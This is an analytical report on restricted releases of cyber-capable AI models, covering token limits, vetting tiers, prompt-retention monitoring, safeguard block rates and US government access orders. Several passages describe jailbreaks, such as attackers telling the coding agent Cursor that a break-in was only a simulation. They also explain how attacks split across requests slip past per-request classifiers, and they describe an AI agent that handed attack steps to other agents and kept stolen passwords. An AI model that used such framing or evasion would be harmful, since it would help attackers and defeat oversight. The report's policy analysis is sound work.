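In long computer attacks, the danger depends on how much the model is used, at least for one model at one time. The model gets further with more tokens, and it cannot carry out some attacks with fewer than a certain number. The harm from a single dangerous answer does not depend on the amount used, and the evidence is not good enough to say whether the amount matters for beginners in a laboratory. Even for long attacks, the useful and harmful amounts overlap so much that a limit low enough to stop many attacks would also block much useful work.

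Defenders may need more tokens than attackers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program has 20 flaws and each takes 5 million tokens to find. An attacker who needs only one flaw would use 5 million tokens, while a maintainer who wants to fix all 20 would need 100 million. With a limit of 10 million, the attacker could still find a flaw, but the maintainer would have 18 left to find. The limit would stop an attacker who also had to carry out something like the 32-step attack, which took at least 30 million tokens, but any limit low enough to do that would also stop the maintainer from finding all the flaws.

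AISI's work defending its own systems gives this worry some support. It had several recent models look for weaknesses in those systems, and every model found something worth fixing. AISI expects that models with larger token budgets could find more. Price does little to deter attackers, since AISI's hacking runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average and always less than $60.

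A limit might still be worth having for unapproved users, most of whom would never use anywhere near 30 million tokens on one hacking task. It would force an attacker to use several accounts or work more slowly, which gives the supplier more chances to notice the attack. Approved defenders would need far higher limits, so the supplier would have to rely on vetting and monitoring them instead.

### How quickly a fixed limit becomes out of date

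More capable models can do more with the same number of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally used fewer tokens on the hacking tasks they could solve, and also solved harder ones. AISI has kept one of its test limits at 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. At that limit, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was solving all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and each of those tasks takes an expert at least eight hours.

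AISI's figures also allow a rough estimate of how fast a safety limit would have to fall. For one recent model, raising the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, increased the length of task it could reliably complete sixfold, from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. In February 2026 AISI estimated that new models were doubling the length of task they could complete every 4.7 months at a fixed budget, which would produce the same sixfold gain in about a year. To hold the danger steady, a supplier would have to cut its token limit each year to a twentieth of the previous year's. This calculation combines one model's curve with a trend across many models, so the true figure could be quite different. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well ahead of the trend, which suggests that the limit might have to fall even faster.

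Such cuts would increasingly hinder honest users. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance levels off in every generation of models, but that the largest budget that still improves results grows from one generation to the next. A limit that once barely affected a defender, because the model's performance had leveled off before reaching it, would cut off productive work by its successor.

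The mathematics problems show a similar pace, although less clearly. By 29 October 2026, about two months after the benchmark began, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. We don't know what the solutions cost, so we can't tell how much of the progress came from a better model and how much from a larger budget.

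A supplier that relied on a token limit would therefore need to repeat the tests for every new model, and for updates that keep the same name. AISI had already tested one version of Mythos Preview before a later version first completed its industrial simulation.

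## The record of restricted AI releases, 2019 to December 2026

AI companies that restrict a model usually control who may use it and for what, but they have hardly ever limited the amount of use for safety reasons. Restricted releases go back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text. OpenAI held back the full version because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news.

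### GPT-2 and GPT-3

From May 2019 OpenAI released increasingly large versions of GPT-2, ending in November with the full model of 1.5 billion parameters. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that the feared harms never appeared, probably in part because similar models had become available by then. The absence of harm is little evidence of whether the delay was wise, since the delay may have prevented harm or the model may never have been dangerous. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that a staged release was very useful for a model that others could replicate so easily, but thought it might set a precedent.

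OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 as a hosted service, keeping the weights on its own servers and admitting users from a waiting list. It dropped the waiting list in November 2021 but kept the hosted service much longer. According to The Decoder, the usual practice became to test a model, add safeguards and then release it to everyone.

### Project Glasswing and what followed

Anthropic again withheld a model from general release on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. It supplied the model only through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. It did not plan to sell Mythos Preview generally, because it first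 wanted safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. It intended to refine these safeguards on a less capable model.

Anthropic had more specific evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine by connecting to it. Mythos Preview was also far better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at turning flaws into attacks. In a test on Firefox browser vulnerabilities, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

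In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic was ranking defenders by how many others rely on them, as advocates of differential access recommend. It also required each new partner to meet its security standards first. But it thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools, more than a programme with 200 members could reach.

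In the same announcement, dated 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor any other developer it knew of had safeguards robust enough for general release. Within ten days it had launched Claude Fable 5, the same model as Mythos 5 with safeguards added. The launch is easier to reconcile with the announcement if we distinguish how well safeguards stop misuse from how much legitimate work they block. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its generally available models are conservative and block most cybersecurity work. Anthropic could release Fable because it accepted that the safeguards would block a great deal of legitimate work, and its verification programmes are for the people affected.

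After a June suspension ordered by the US government, Anthropic widened access to Mythos in steps. In August, business customers gained indirect access through Claude Security. In October, Anthropic formed the present Cyber Verification Program by merging Glasswing with an earlier programme that had given vetted security teams fewer blocks on the company's less capable models. At the end of November, it opened a version for American public bodies on a government cloud service.

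### What applicants must show

The programme has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out in detail.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work unlocked | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming that a suspected flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight systems |
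| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, longer at present | None |

An application goes through these steps:

1. The applicant proves its identity. An individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and submits one application for everyone.
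2. It describes its security work and how it will use Claude.
3. It declares that it has certain protections in place. For Defense Access these are multi-factor authentication and access keys that it replaces at least every seven days. Red Team Access adds background checks, company-controlled devices and controls on outgoing network traffic.
4. For Red Team Access, it supplies evidence of its work. A testing firm needs one item, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. An in-house team must show that its employer has a proper security programme, that someone with authority over the systems approves each test, and that its members have relevant skills.
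5. Anthropic decides. For Specialized Access it reviews each organisation together with the US government.
6. The organisation's administrator switches on access, usually for chosen staff. They may work only on the organisation's own systems, and serving clients needs separate approval.

A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. The identity documents should make it hard to reapply under a new name, so the attacker in the earlier example, who submits ten applications hoping that one succeeds, would need ten passports or ten registered companies. The identity check also happens before any use of the model, rather than after heavy use.

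The other steps are weaker. An organisation only has to attest to its protections, and the fentanyl programme shows that a signed statement can mean little. The evidence for Red Team Access mainly shows that a firm is good at breaking into computers, as a skilled criminal group would be. An accreditation or a long public record gives a firm something to lose, but a single credit for finding a recent flaw is much less reassuring, particularly now that AI models find flaws so easily.

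Anthropic may also refuse an honest applicant because of the applicant's circumstances. Under an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, it may refuse if there is a risk that a government could compel access, or that an applicant whose main customers are military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies will pass capabilities on.

All tiers, including those for approved users, forbid mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. They also forbid any request with a stated malicious intent, but attackers seldom state one. Mediasat reported that in August, hackers told the coding agent Cursor that a break-in was only a simulation and used it to attack seven companies.

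The biology safeguards also stay in place for users approved for cybersecurity work. Biologists apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. A blanket block on biology would hinder useful research like theirs. For example, Mythos 5.2 developed a method for predicting the protein shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies, and Mediasat reports that it accurately modelled 28 of 34 shells in testing.

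### Limits on people, not on use

Anthropic publishes no safety cap on how much an approved user may do. On the Max and Ultra subscription plans, customers can use up to half of their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable combined, then pay for more. Anthropic applies the same usage rules to both models, so these limits ration capacity and are unrelated to the safeguards.

The caps on people do look like safety measures. Administrators count towards the limit of 75 or 25 people, and on Anthropic's developer platform, if an organisation exceeds its limit, everyone in it loses access until it is back within the limit. If each person had an independent 1% chance of misusing a login or letting someone steal it, the chance of at least one such failure would be 53% with 75 people and 22% with 25. But the caps apply to each organisation, so the total number of people allowed access still rises with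 every organisation Anthropic approves.

Anthropic also limits how long a stolen login stays useful. Access keys for Defense Access expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys there. These limits are a sensible response to the kind of failure that let outsiders use Mythos Preview in April. They would do less to stop an approved contractor from willingly sharing access, because the contractor can log in again.

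### Selling the findings instead of the model

Most companies that want their software checked don't need direct access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access and can steer the model. Claude Security customers don't have that access, so they cannot ask Mythos to write an exploit. They select a collection of code, Mythos scans it, and they receive a list of flaws, each with a type, severity rating, confidence rating and suggested fix. A person must approve every fix.

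Anthropic also lets partners build Mythos into their own security products on similar terms. By October it was accepting applications from firms whose staff use the model on a client's behalf and give the client only the finished work. It later began accepting defensive products in which customers can't direct the model. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts.

This arrangement is the closest thing in AI to giving a drug under observation in a clinic. It still releases some dangerous information, because an attacker can use a list of flaws to see where to look. The service is meant for code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source program, and Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement how it checks ownership. An attacker would still have to turn a flaw into a working exploit, the step where Mythos Preview improved most on earlier models.

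### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI also supplied GPT-5.4-Cyber to approved users through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, and it restricted GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice of an article in TIME, cites GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos as examples of this growing practice.

OpenAI's current programme, Daybreak, has two parts. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-6 Cyber, and Daybreak Blue gives access to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The names presumably come from the security trade, in which a red team attacks a system and a blue team defends it. JPMorgan Chase is using OpenAI's cyber models for red teaming and penetration testing, and the bank's staff decide what to change. OpenAI announced access for "eligible" customers of Amazon's cloud service but did not list what they must show to qualify,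 so its vetting is harder to assess than Anthropic's.

OpenAI mentions no cap on use in that announcement, and it is subsidising use by companies in essential services with up to $25 million in credits. At $50,000 each, that covers up to 500 companies. If defenders need more tokens than attackers, as the example with 20 flaws suggested, paying for defenders' tokens makes more sense than capping them.

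Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 76.3% for the company's model and 61% for GPT-6 Cyber in tests of multistage cyber operations. According to a footnote, each company's score comes from different tasks, so the two figures can't show which model is more dangerous.

### Thirty days of prompts

Customers have resisted monitoring more than any other part of these programmes. In June Anthropic announced that it would keep all customers' prompts to Mythos and Fable, and all the models' replies, for 30 days. Many businesses were used to "zero data retention", under which the supplier keeps nothing. Anthropic wanted the records because a careful attacker can split an operation into requests that each look harmless, and a classifier that checks one request at a time could easily miss it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026)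 describes one operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent handed parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next.

The objections were about confidentiality. Forrester, a firm that advises businesses on technology, warned in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that safety monitoring now sat close to potential government access. Anthropic had predicted in a report, quoted in Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, that the policy would be unpopular and could damage the business, "especially if competitors do not follow". OpenAI did not follow, and offers zero data retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models. It is also testing a method that would hide prompts from OpenAI even while its computers process them.

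In September, Anthropic relented and let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention while it finished a system to monitor them without holding their data, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). Anthropic had kept records to protect against attacks split across several requests. Until the new system was ready, the safeguards for those customers checked requests only one at a time and lacked that protection.

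The new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, opened as a public beta on 23 November and works like this:

1. The customer's prompts and the model's answers go into cloud storage that the customer controls and encrypts with its own keys. They stay there for 30 days.
2. From time to time, automated software scans the stored data for signs of an attack spread over many requests. Metz puts each scan at 15 minutes.
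3. If the software finds something suspicious, it creates a "Safety Case", which lists the kind of harm and the identifiers of the transcripts, but not their text.
4. The customer's security team reads the transcripts and reports back, as Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, explains. Anthropic receives an alert but cannot read the conversations.

This should work well against a thief who has stolen an employee's login, or an AI agent that has started doing things nobody asked for, because the customer is then a victim and wants to know. It is much weaker if the customer is the attacker, because the customer is then reviewing the evidence against itself. Anthropic could still withdraw access from an organisation that keeps triggering alerts and never explains them, but it would have to decide without seeing what had happened.

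The Cyber Verification Program normally requires that people at Anthropic can review automated warnings. Anthropic makes an exception for organisations that already have zero retention. They got that status because they needed confidentiality, which has no obvious connection with how dangerous they would be as users. Because Anthropic monitors these organisations less closely, it has to rely more on its vetting.

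### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic reported that by late May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* (2026), a notice from Thailand's national computer emergency team, gives a related count of 6,202 such flaws in over 1,000 open-source projects. In October Anthropic reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that its own scans of open-source software had found 5,500 more by October. About a quarter of the total, over 33,000, were high or critical.

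ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) explains that the October figures come from 33 reports in a survey of some of the partners, and that organisations sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. It may have simply scaled up the survey results, since 33 reports from about 200 partners would be about one in six. But partners who found a lot had more reason to answer the survey, so the others may have found much less.

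The totals count flaws that defenders found, but a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough. This admission is more believable than the company's totals because a company has little reason to invent a disappointing result. Anthropic's remedies include engineers who work on site with operators of power and water systems, free scans for open-source projects, and $35 million of credits to help maintainers repair their code.

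More scanning also means more work for maintainers, many of them volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, wrote in the spring that reports made with AI took up hours of his day, although many were very good.

Firefox is the best-documented success. In March, Mozilla shipped fixes for flaws that Opus 4.6 had found. It then used Mythos Preview to find 271 more. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, says each round has left fewer and subtler bugs, according to Help Net Security. He also says Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's vulnerability discovery figures. Both statements can be true if stronger models find bugs that weaker ones missed. In that case, defenders need early access to each new generation, because repairing a program once isn't enough.

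Another partner, the contractor Booz Allen, told Anthropic that one analyst with Mythos Preview had reviewed eight systems in twelve days, which Booz Allen thought would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. Anthropic reported this in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026), an article promoting the product, and Grinstead's praise likewise appeared with the launch of a new model.

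### What outsiders could check

Simon Willison, an independent developer, checked one of Anthropic's claims against the public source code. He found the OpenBSD repair there and confirmed that the lines around it were 27 years old (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). This shows that the flaw was real and that OpenBSD's developers had fixed it two weeks before Anthropic announced the project.

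Broader checks have been less favourable. According to State of AI, an unsigned website, a researcher named Garrity searched the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and found 75 entries that mentioned Anthropic. Only 40 of these might have come from Glasswing, and 28 of those were in Firefox. The gap between 40 and many thousands is large, but it does not show that Anthropic exaggerated, because companies often repair flaws in their private systems without a public entry and may delay publication until users have installed the fix. Still, outsiders can't confirm most of the total.

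The same website reports that the security firm Aisle reproduced Anthropic's discoveries with older, cheaper, publicly available models. Finding a flaw is usually easier once someone else has announced it, so this result may overstate the older models' ability. But Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman, quoted in early April, said that AI-written reports had suddenly become good about a month earlier, and most people who sent such reports presumably had no access to Mythos. Restricting Mythos Preview may therefore have done more to keep attackers from writing exploits than to keep them from finding flaws.

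We can't tell from this evidence how many attacks the restriction prevented, because there is no comparison group. Anthropic chose partners for their importance and required good security, so these partners would differ from other companies even without Mythos. A company with early access might suffer fewer break-ins because it fixed its software, or because it already had a better security team.

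Anthropic could measure how access affects repairs of serious flaws without refusing any applicant. It says reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. If it reviewed equally qualified applicants in random order, some would get access weeks before others by chance. It could then compare how many serious flaws the two groups repaired in those weeks. Break-ins are too rare to compare over such a short period, and a longer delay might be hard to justify.

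### How often the safeguards get in the way

Anthropic tested whether its access tiers work as intended by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges that imitate multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each under each tier's safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results. For a user without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts on the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50.

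With no safeguards, the model succeeds 67.6% of the time, almost the same as the 34 out of 50 with Red Team approval. On these tasks, Red Team approval therefore removes all the protection the safeguards provide, leaving only Anthropic's choice of users to prevent misuse. The four successes under Defense Access also matter, because an individual can get that tier within days. They may all come from one unusually harmless-looking challenge, or they may mean that a persistent user succeeds 8% of the time. The test used ordinary attempts, so it doesn't show what someone trying to evade the safeguards could achieve.

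Blocks on honest users are harder to count. According to Forrester, Anthropic said in June that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Most of those sessions could still be harmless. If 5,000 of 100,000 sessions triggered the safeguards and 100 of those 5,000 were harmful, the safeguards would interrupt 49 harmless sessions for every harmful one. The interruption is milder than a rejected application because an older model answers in Fable's place.

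Anthropic reports that blocks fell 55% from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, with falls of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. These figures imply that roughly three quarters of the earlier blocks concerned cybersecurity. They count all blocks, not only mistaken ones. Most of the requests that are no longer blocked are probably harmless, because harmful requests are rare, but outsiders cannot rule out that Anthropic simply relaxed the rules unless it publishes how many known attacks each version stops.

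For many users, the safeguards now matter more than which model they get. In a test of finding 1,829 already public vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. The two are roughly equal on Anthropic's other tests of this skill, according to a footnote reported by Mediasat. Anyone can buy Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on. An approved security team that could use only Opus with safeguards off would therefore lose fairly little, while a team using Mythos with Fable's safeguards could hardly do its job.

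### How long a restriction stays useful

A restriction on one company's model matters less once people can get the same abilities elsewhere. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack within about a month of the institute's first report that Mythos Preview had done so. The restriction on Mythos still served a purpose, because OpenAI can also add safeguards and cut off users. An open-weight model of similar ability would leave the restriction with much less purpose, because no company could withdraw that model.

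In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview in 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and thought they might release them without safeguards. Booz Allen's president of national cybersecurity says the firm's research still shows US models clearly ahead of other countries' models at finding vulnerabilities. The firm sells security services to the government, so he is not a neutral judge.

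Competitors can shorten the period by distillation, or training another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic claims that this happens on an industrial scale and can reproduce Claude's abilities without its safeguards. It also claims that the techniques in Fable 5.2 cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, according to Help Net Security. A 90% cut may still only delay a distiller who can open ten times as many accounts.

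A restriction has to last long enough for defenders to fix flaws as well as find them. As an invented example, suppose that defenders have six months before an equivalent unrestricted model appears, that they find flaws at a steady rate, and that it takes four months to verify each flaw and to write and install a fix. Only the flaws found in the first two months, a third of the total, would be fixed in time. If repair took two months, two thirds would be. A model that found twice as many flaws would not raise this proportion, and would lower it if maintainers fell behind. Faster repair therefore helps more than better searching, which is consistent with Anthropic's shift of money and staff towards patching.

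Defenders also lose part of their advantage if the restriction keeps out the people who would do the repairs. Glasswing began with some of the world's richest technology companies, which already had large security teams. Individual maintainers could apply through a separate scheme for open-source developers. The tier that now admits them on standard terms opened only in October, six months into a period that began in April and might last eight to fourteen months.

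### Publicity and scarce computing power

Critics called OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 a publicity stunt, and Anthropic faced the same suspicion over Mythos. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended GPT-2's staged release before the US Congress when he was OpenAI's policy director. Willison agrees that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz". Anthropic had a lot to gain from attention in 2026 because it went public that November, in what Metz calls the largest initial offering in history.

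Willison nevertheless thought the caution was justified, because experienced maintainers and security researchers were independently reporting the same jump in ability. Fortune (2026) provides a little more support. In March it reported on a draft blog post that Anthropic had accidentally made public, which warned that Mythos was far ahead of other models in cyber skills. Anthropic was making this claim before it planned to publish it, but a draft announcement is still promotional writing. The AI Security Institute's later tests are better evidence, since they came from outside the company and found that no earlier model had completed the institute's simulated attack.

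Anthropic kept prompts even though it predicted that this would drive customers away, which also counts against the idea that it was purely a publicity stunt. It retreated after three months, so its willingness to lose money for safety had limits. The danger could be real even if Anthropic benefited commercially, so proving that the company enjoyed the attention would not prove that Mythos was safe to sell.

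Another possible motive is a shortage of computing power, which would give a company reason to admit few customers and charge them a lot. This is plausible for April and May. After the free credits ran out, Mythos Preview was to cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, compared with $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2. But a shortage doesn't fit the period since June, when Anthropic began selling the same underlying model to everyone as Fable. Fable uses as much computing power per token as Mythos and costs the same, so a shortage can't explain why customers need approval to ask for an exploit but not to ask for an operating system.

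## Disputes over who chooses the approved users

A company that decides who may have a dangerous product can use that power to keep out competitors. Generic drug makers complained about this for years before Congress gave them a remedy. The United States government has also begun to claim a say in who may use AI models, and in June 2026 one of its orders led Anthropic to switch off two models for all customers worldwide.

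### How drug restrictions kept out generic competitors

To win approval, a generic drug maker has to show that its tablets deliver the same amount of the drug into the blood as the original, at about the same rate, so it needs original tablets to give to volunteers. It can buy most drugs from a wholesaler, but under a strict REMS the wholesaler may supply only certified pharmacies. The generic drug maker then has to ask the original manufacturer, which will lose sales if the tests succeed.

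In 2014 Mylan, a generic drug company, sued Celgene, which sold thalidomide and lenalidomide in the United States. Mylan alleged that Celgene had used both drugs' safety programmes as an excuse to refuse it samples. Celgene maintained that it had no duty to help a competitor and that its safety concerns were real. Those concerns were plausible, because even a small amount of thalidomide can harm an embryo. But a generic company can test the drugs on volunteers who cannot become pregnant, and the FDA can review its precautions. The companies settled in 2019, so no jury decided whether safety was Celgene's real reason.

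The law already forbade manufacturers from using a REMS to block or delay a generic. The FDA could tell a manufacturer that selling samples would not break the programme's rules, but it could not make it sell them.

Jazz, which makes sodium oxybate, had a different advantage because it held patents on its single-pharmacy system. The law generally required an original drug and its generics to share one safety programme, so a generic company had to negotiate with Jazz or persuade the FDA to accept a separate programme. Jazz also added one of the patents to the FDA's official list, which can delay a competitor's approval. Avadel, the rival with the once-nightly version, challenged the listing. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld an order to remove it because the patent covered a distribution system, not a drug or a way of using one.

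Congress had by then passed the CREATES Act, in December 2019. For a drug under strict restrictions, it works like this:

1. The generic company sends the FDA its plan for handling the drug safely. The FDA has 120 days to decide whether the precautions are comparable to those of the existing programme.
2. If the FDA agrees, the company asks the manufacturer for enough of the drug for its tests, on ordinary commercial terms.
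3. If the samples do not arrive within 31 days, the company can sue. A court can order the sale and make the manufacturer pay the legal costs. It can also add a penalty of up to the manufacturer's revenue from the drug during the delay.

The Act protects the manufacturer from liability if the generic company handles the samples carelessly, which removes the best reason to refuse to supply them. It also makes it easier for the FDA to accept a separate safety programme for a generic. Patients face the same restrictions as before, but the FDA, rather than the company with money at stake, now judges whether a competitor's precautions are good enough.

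### Similar conflicts of interest in AI

Anthropic decides which security firms may build Mythos into their products, and it also sells its own product that uses Mythos, Claude Security. Claude Security monitors code as it changes and tracks whether customers fix the flaws, according to Help Net Security. A firm that wants to offer the same service with the same model therefore needs a competitor's permission. There is no sign that Anthropic has refused anyone for this reason, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had.

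Anthropic's measures against distillation are closer to Celgene's refusal to supply samples, because a distiller also needs the original product to copy it. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), when Fable 5 launched, Anthropic notified users whenever an older model answered in its place, unless its software had flagged them for suspected distillation. AI researchers objected that the hidden switch misled people and would hold back open research. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after the launch.

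American law encourages generic companies to copy a drug once its patents expire, but no law gives an AI company the right to copy a rival's model. A version of the CREATES Act for AI would therefore make more sense for independent researchers who need access to test a model than for competitors who want to reproduce it.

### White House resistance and the June executive order

At first Anthropic alone chose who could use Mythos. At the end of April 2026 the White House told the company that it opposed its plan to add about 70 organisations, which would have brought the total to about 120. The concerns were security and computing capacity, according to an unnamed official cited in The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Relations were already poor because Anthropic had refused to let the military use its software unconditionally (The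 Star, *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*, 2026). On 2 June Anthropic announced an even larger expansion. Officials may have dropped their objection by then.

That same day President Trump signed an executive order that gave the government a formal role in choosing the approved users. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide whether a model's hacking skills make it a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government may choose together. A rejected draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive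 Order* (2026). The 30 days cover only the period before the first partners get the model, so the public may wait much longer.

Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence for AI models.

### The directive of 12 June

Ten days later the Commerce Department, which controls exports, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order applied wherever the person lived and included Anthropic's own employees. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time (The Next Web, 2026).

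Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. The immediate trigger was a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration claimed Anthropic had not responded seriously to the warning.

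Vetting Mythos users would have little point if anyone could easily remove Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes this jailbreak as narrow, amounting to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic added that no safeguard in the industry resists every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop almost all new releases.

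More than 80 security experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, sided with Anthropic in an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and concluded that other public models, including Chinese ones, already posed any risks he found, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Security firms had a commercial interest in getting the models back, but that does not refute Stamos's technical point. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

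The government had better grounds for worrying about Mythos, since Anthropic had warned of the model's hacking ability. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials were also concerned that Anthropic had supplied Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. But restricting access by nationality is a crude way to deal with that risk, because a foreign intelligence service could set up an American front company, and the rule also shut out foreigners whom Anthropic knew well enough to employ.

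The US order also shut out an ally. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access, while the American firms Cisco and Dragos kept theirs to the older Mythos Preview. Under differential access, an agency that helps protect Europe would probably be a high priority. According to the Stimson Center, such episodes may lead other countries to choose Chinese AI, since the United States has shown that it can withdraw access to its own at will.

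### Government lists and a secret framework

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers, whom it did not name. The Los Angeles Times reports that the administration had approved them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it had "shared" their participation with the government, which could mean something less than approval. OpenAI had judged that the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold, and it argued that "this kind of government access process" should not become "the long-term default". It accepted the arrangement as a temporary step towards a wider release within weeks.

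The same day, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, which he listed in an annex to his letter. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline. That makes sense if the government had more confidence in a list of known users than in the safeguards.

The following week Commerce withdrew the controls on both models. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to conditions, including proactively detecting and addressing security problems. But the government did not explain what had changed to make the models safe enough.

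In July CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need the government's explicit approval for their lists of partners under a new programme called Gold Eagle. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, a White House official denied that the government approved releases and called participation voluntary. CNBC relied on two unnamed sources, so it is uncertain how much control the government had at that point.

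The administration finished its voluntary framework by 1 August but did not publish it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the administration had not identified which models the framework would probably cover or when testing would start. The "trusted partner" programme offers advanced models before their public release. By September companies were keen to join it, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes widespread confusion about the programme.

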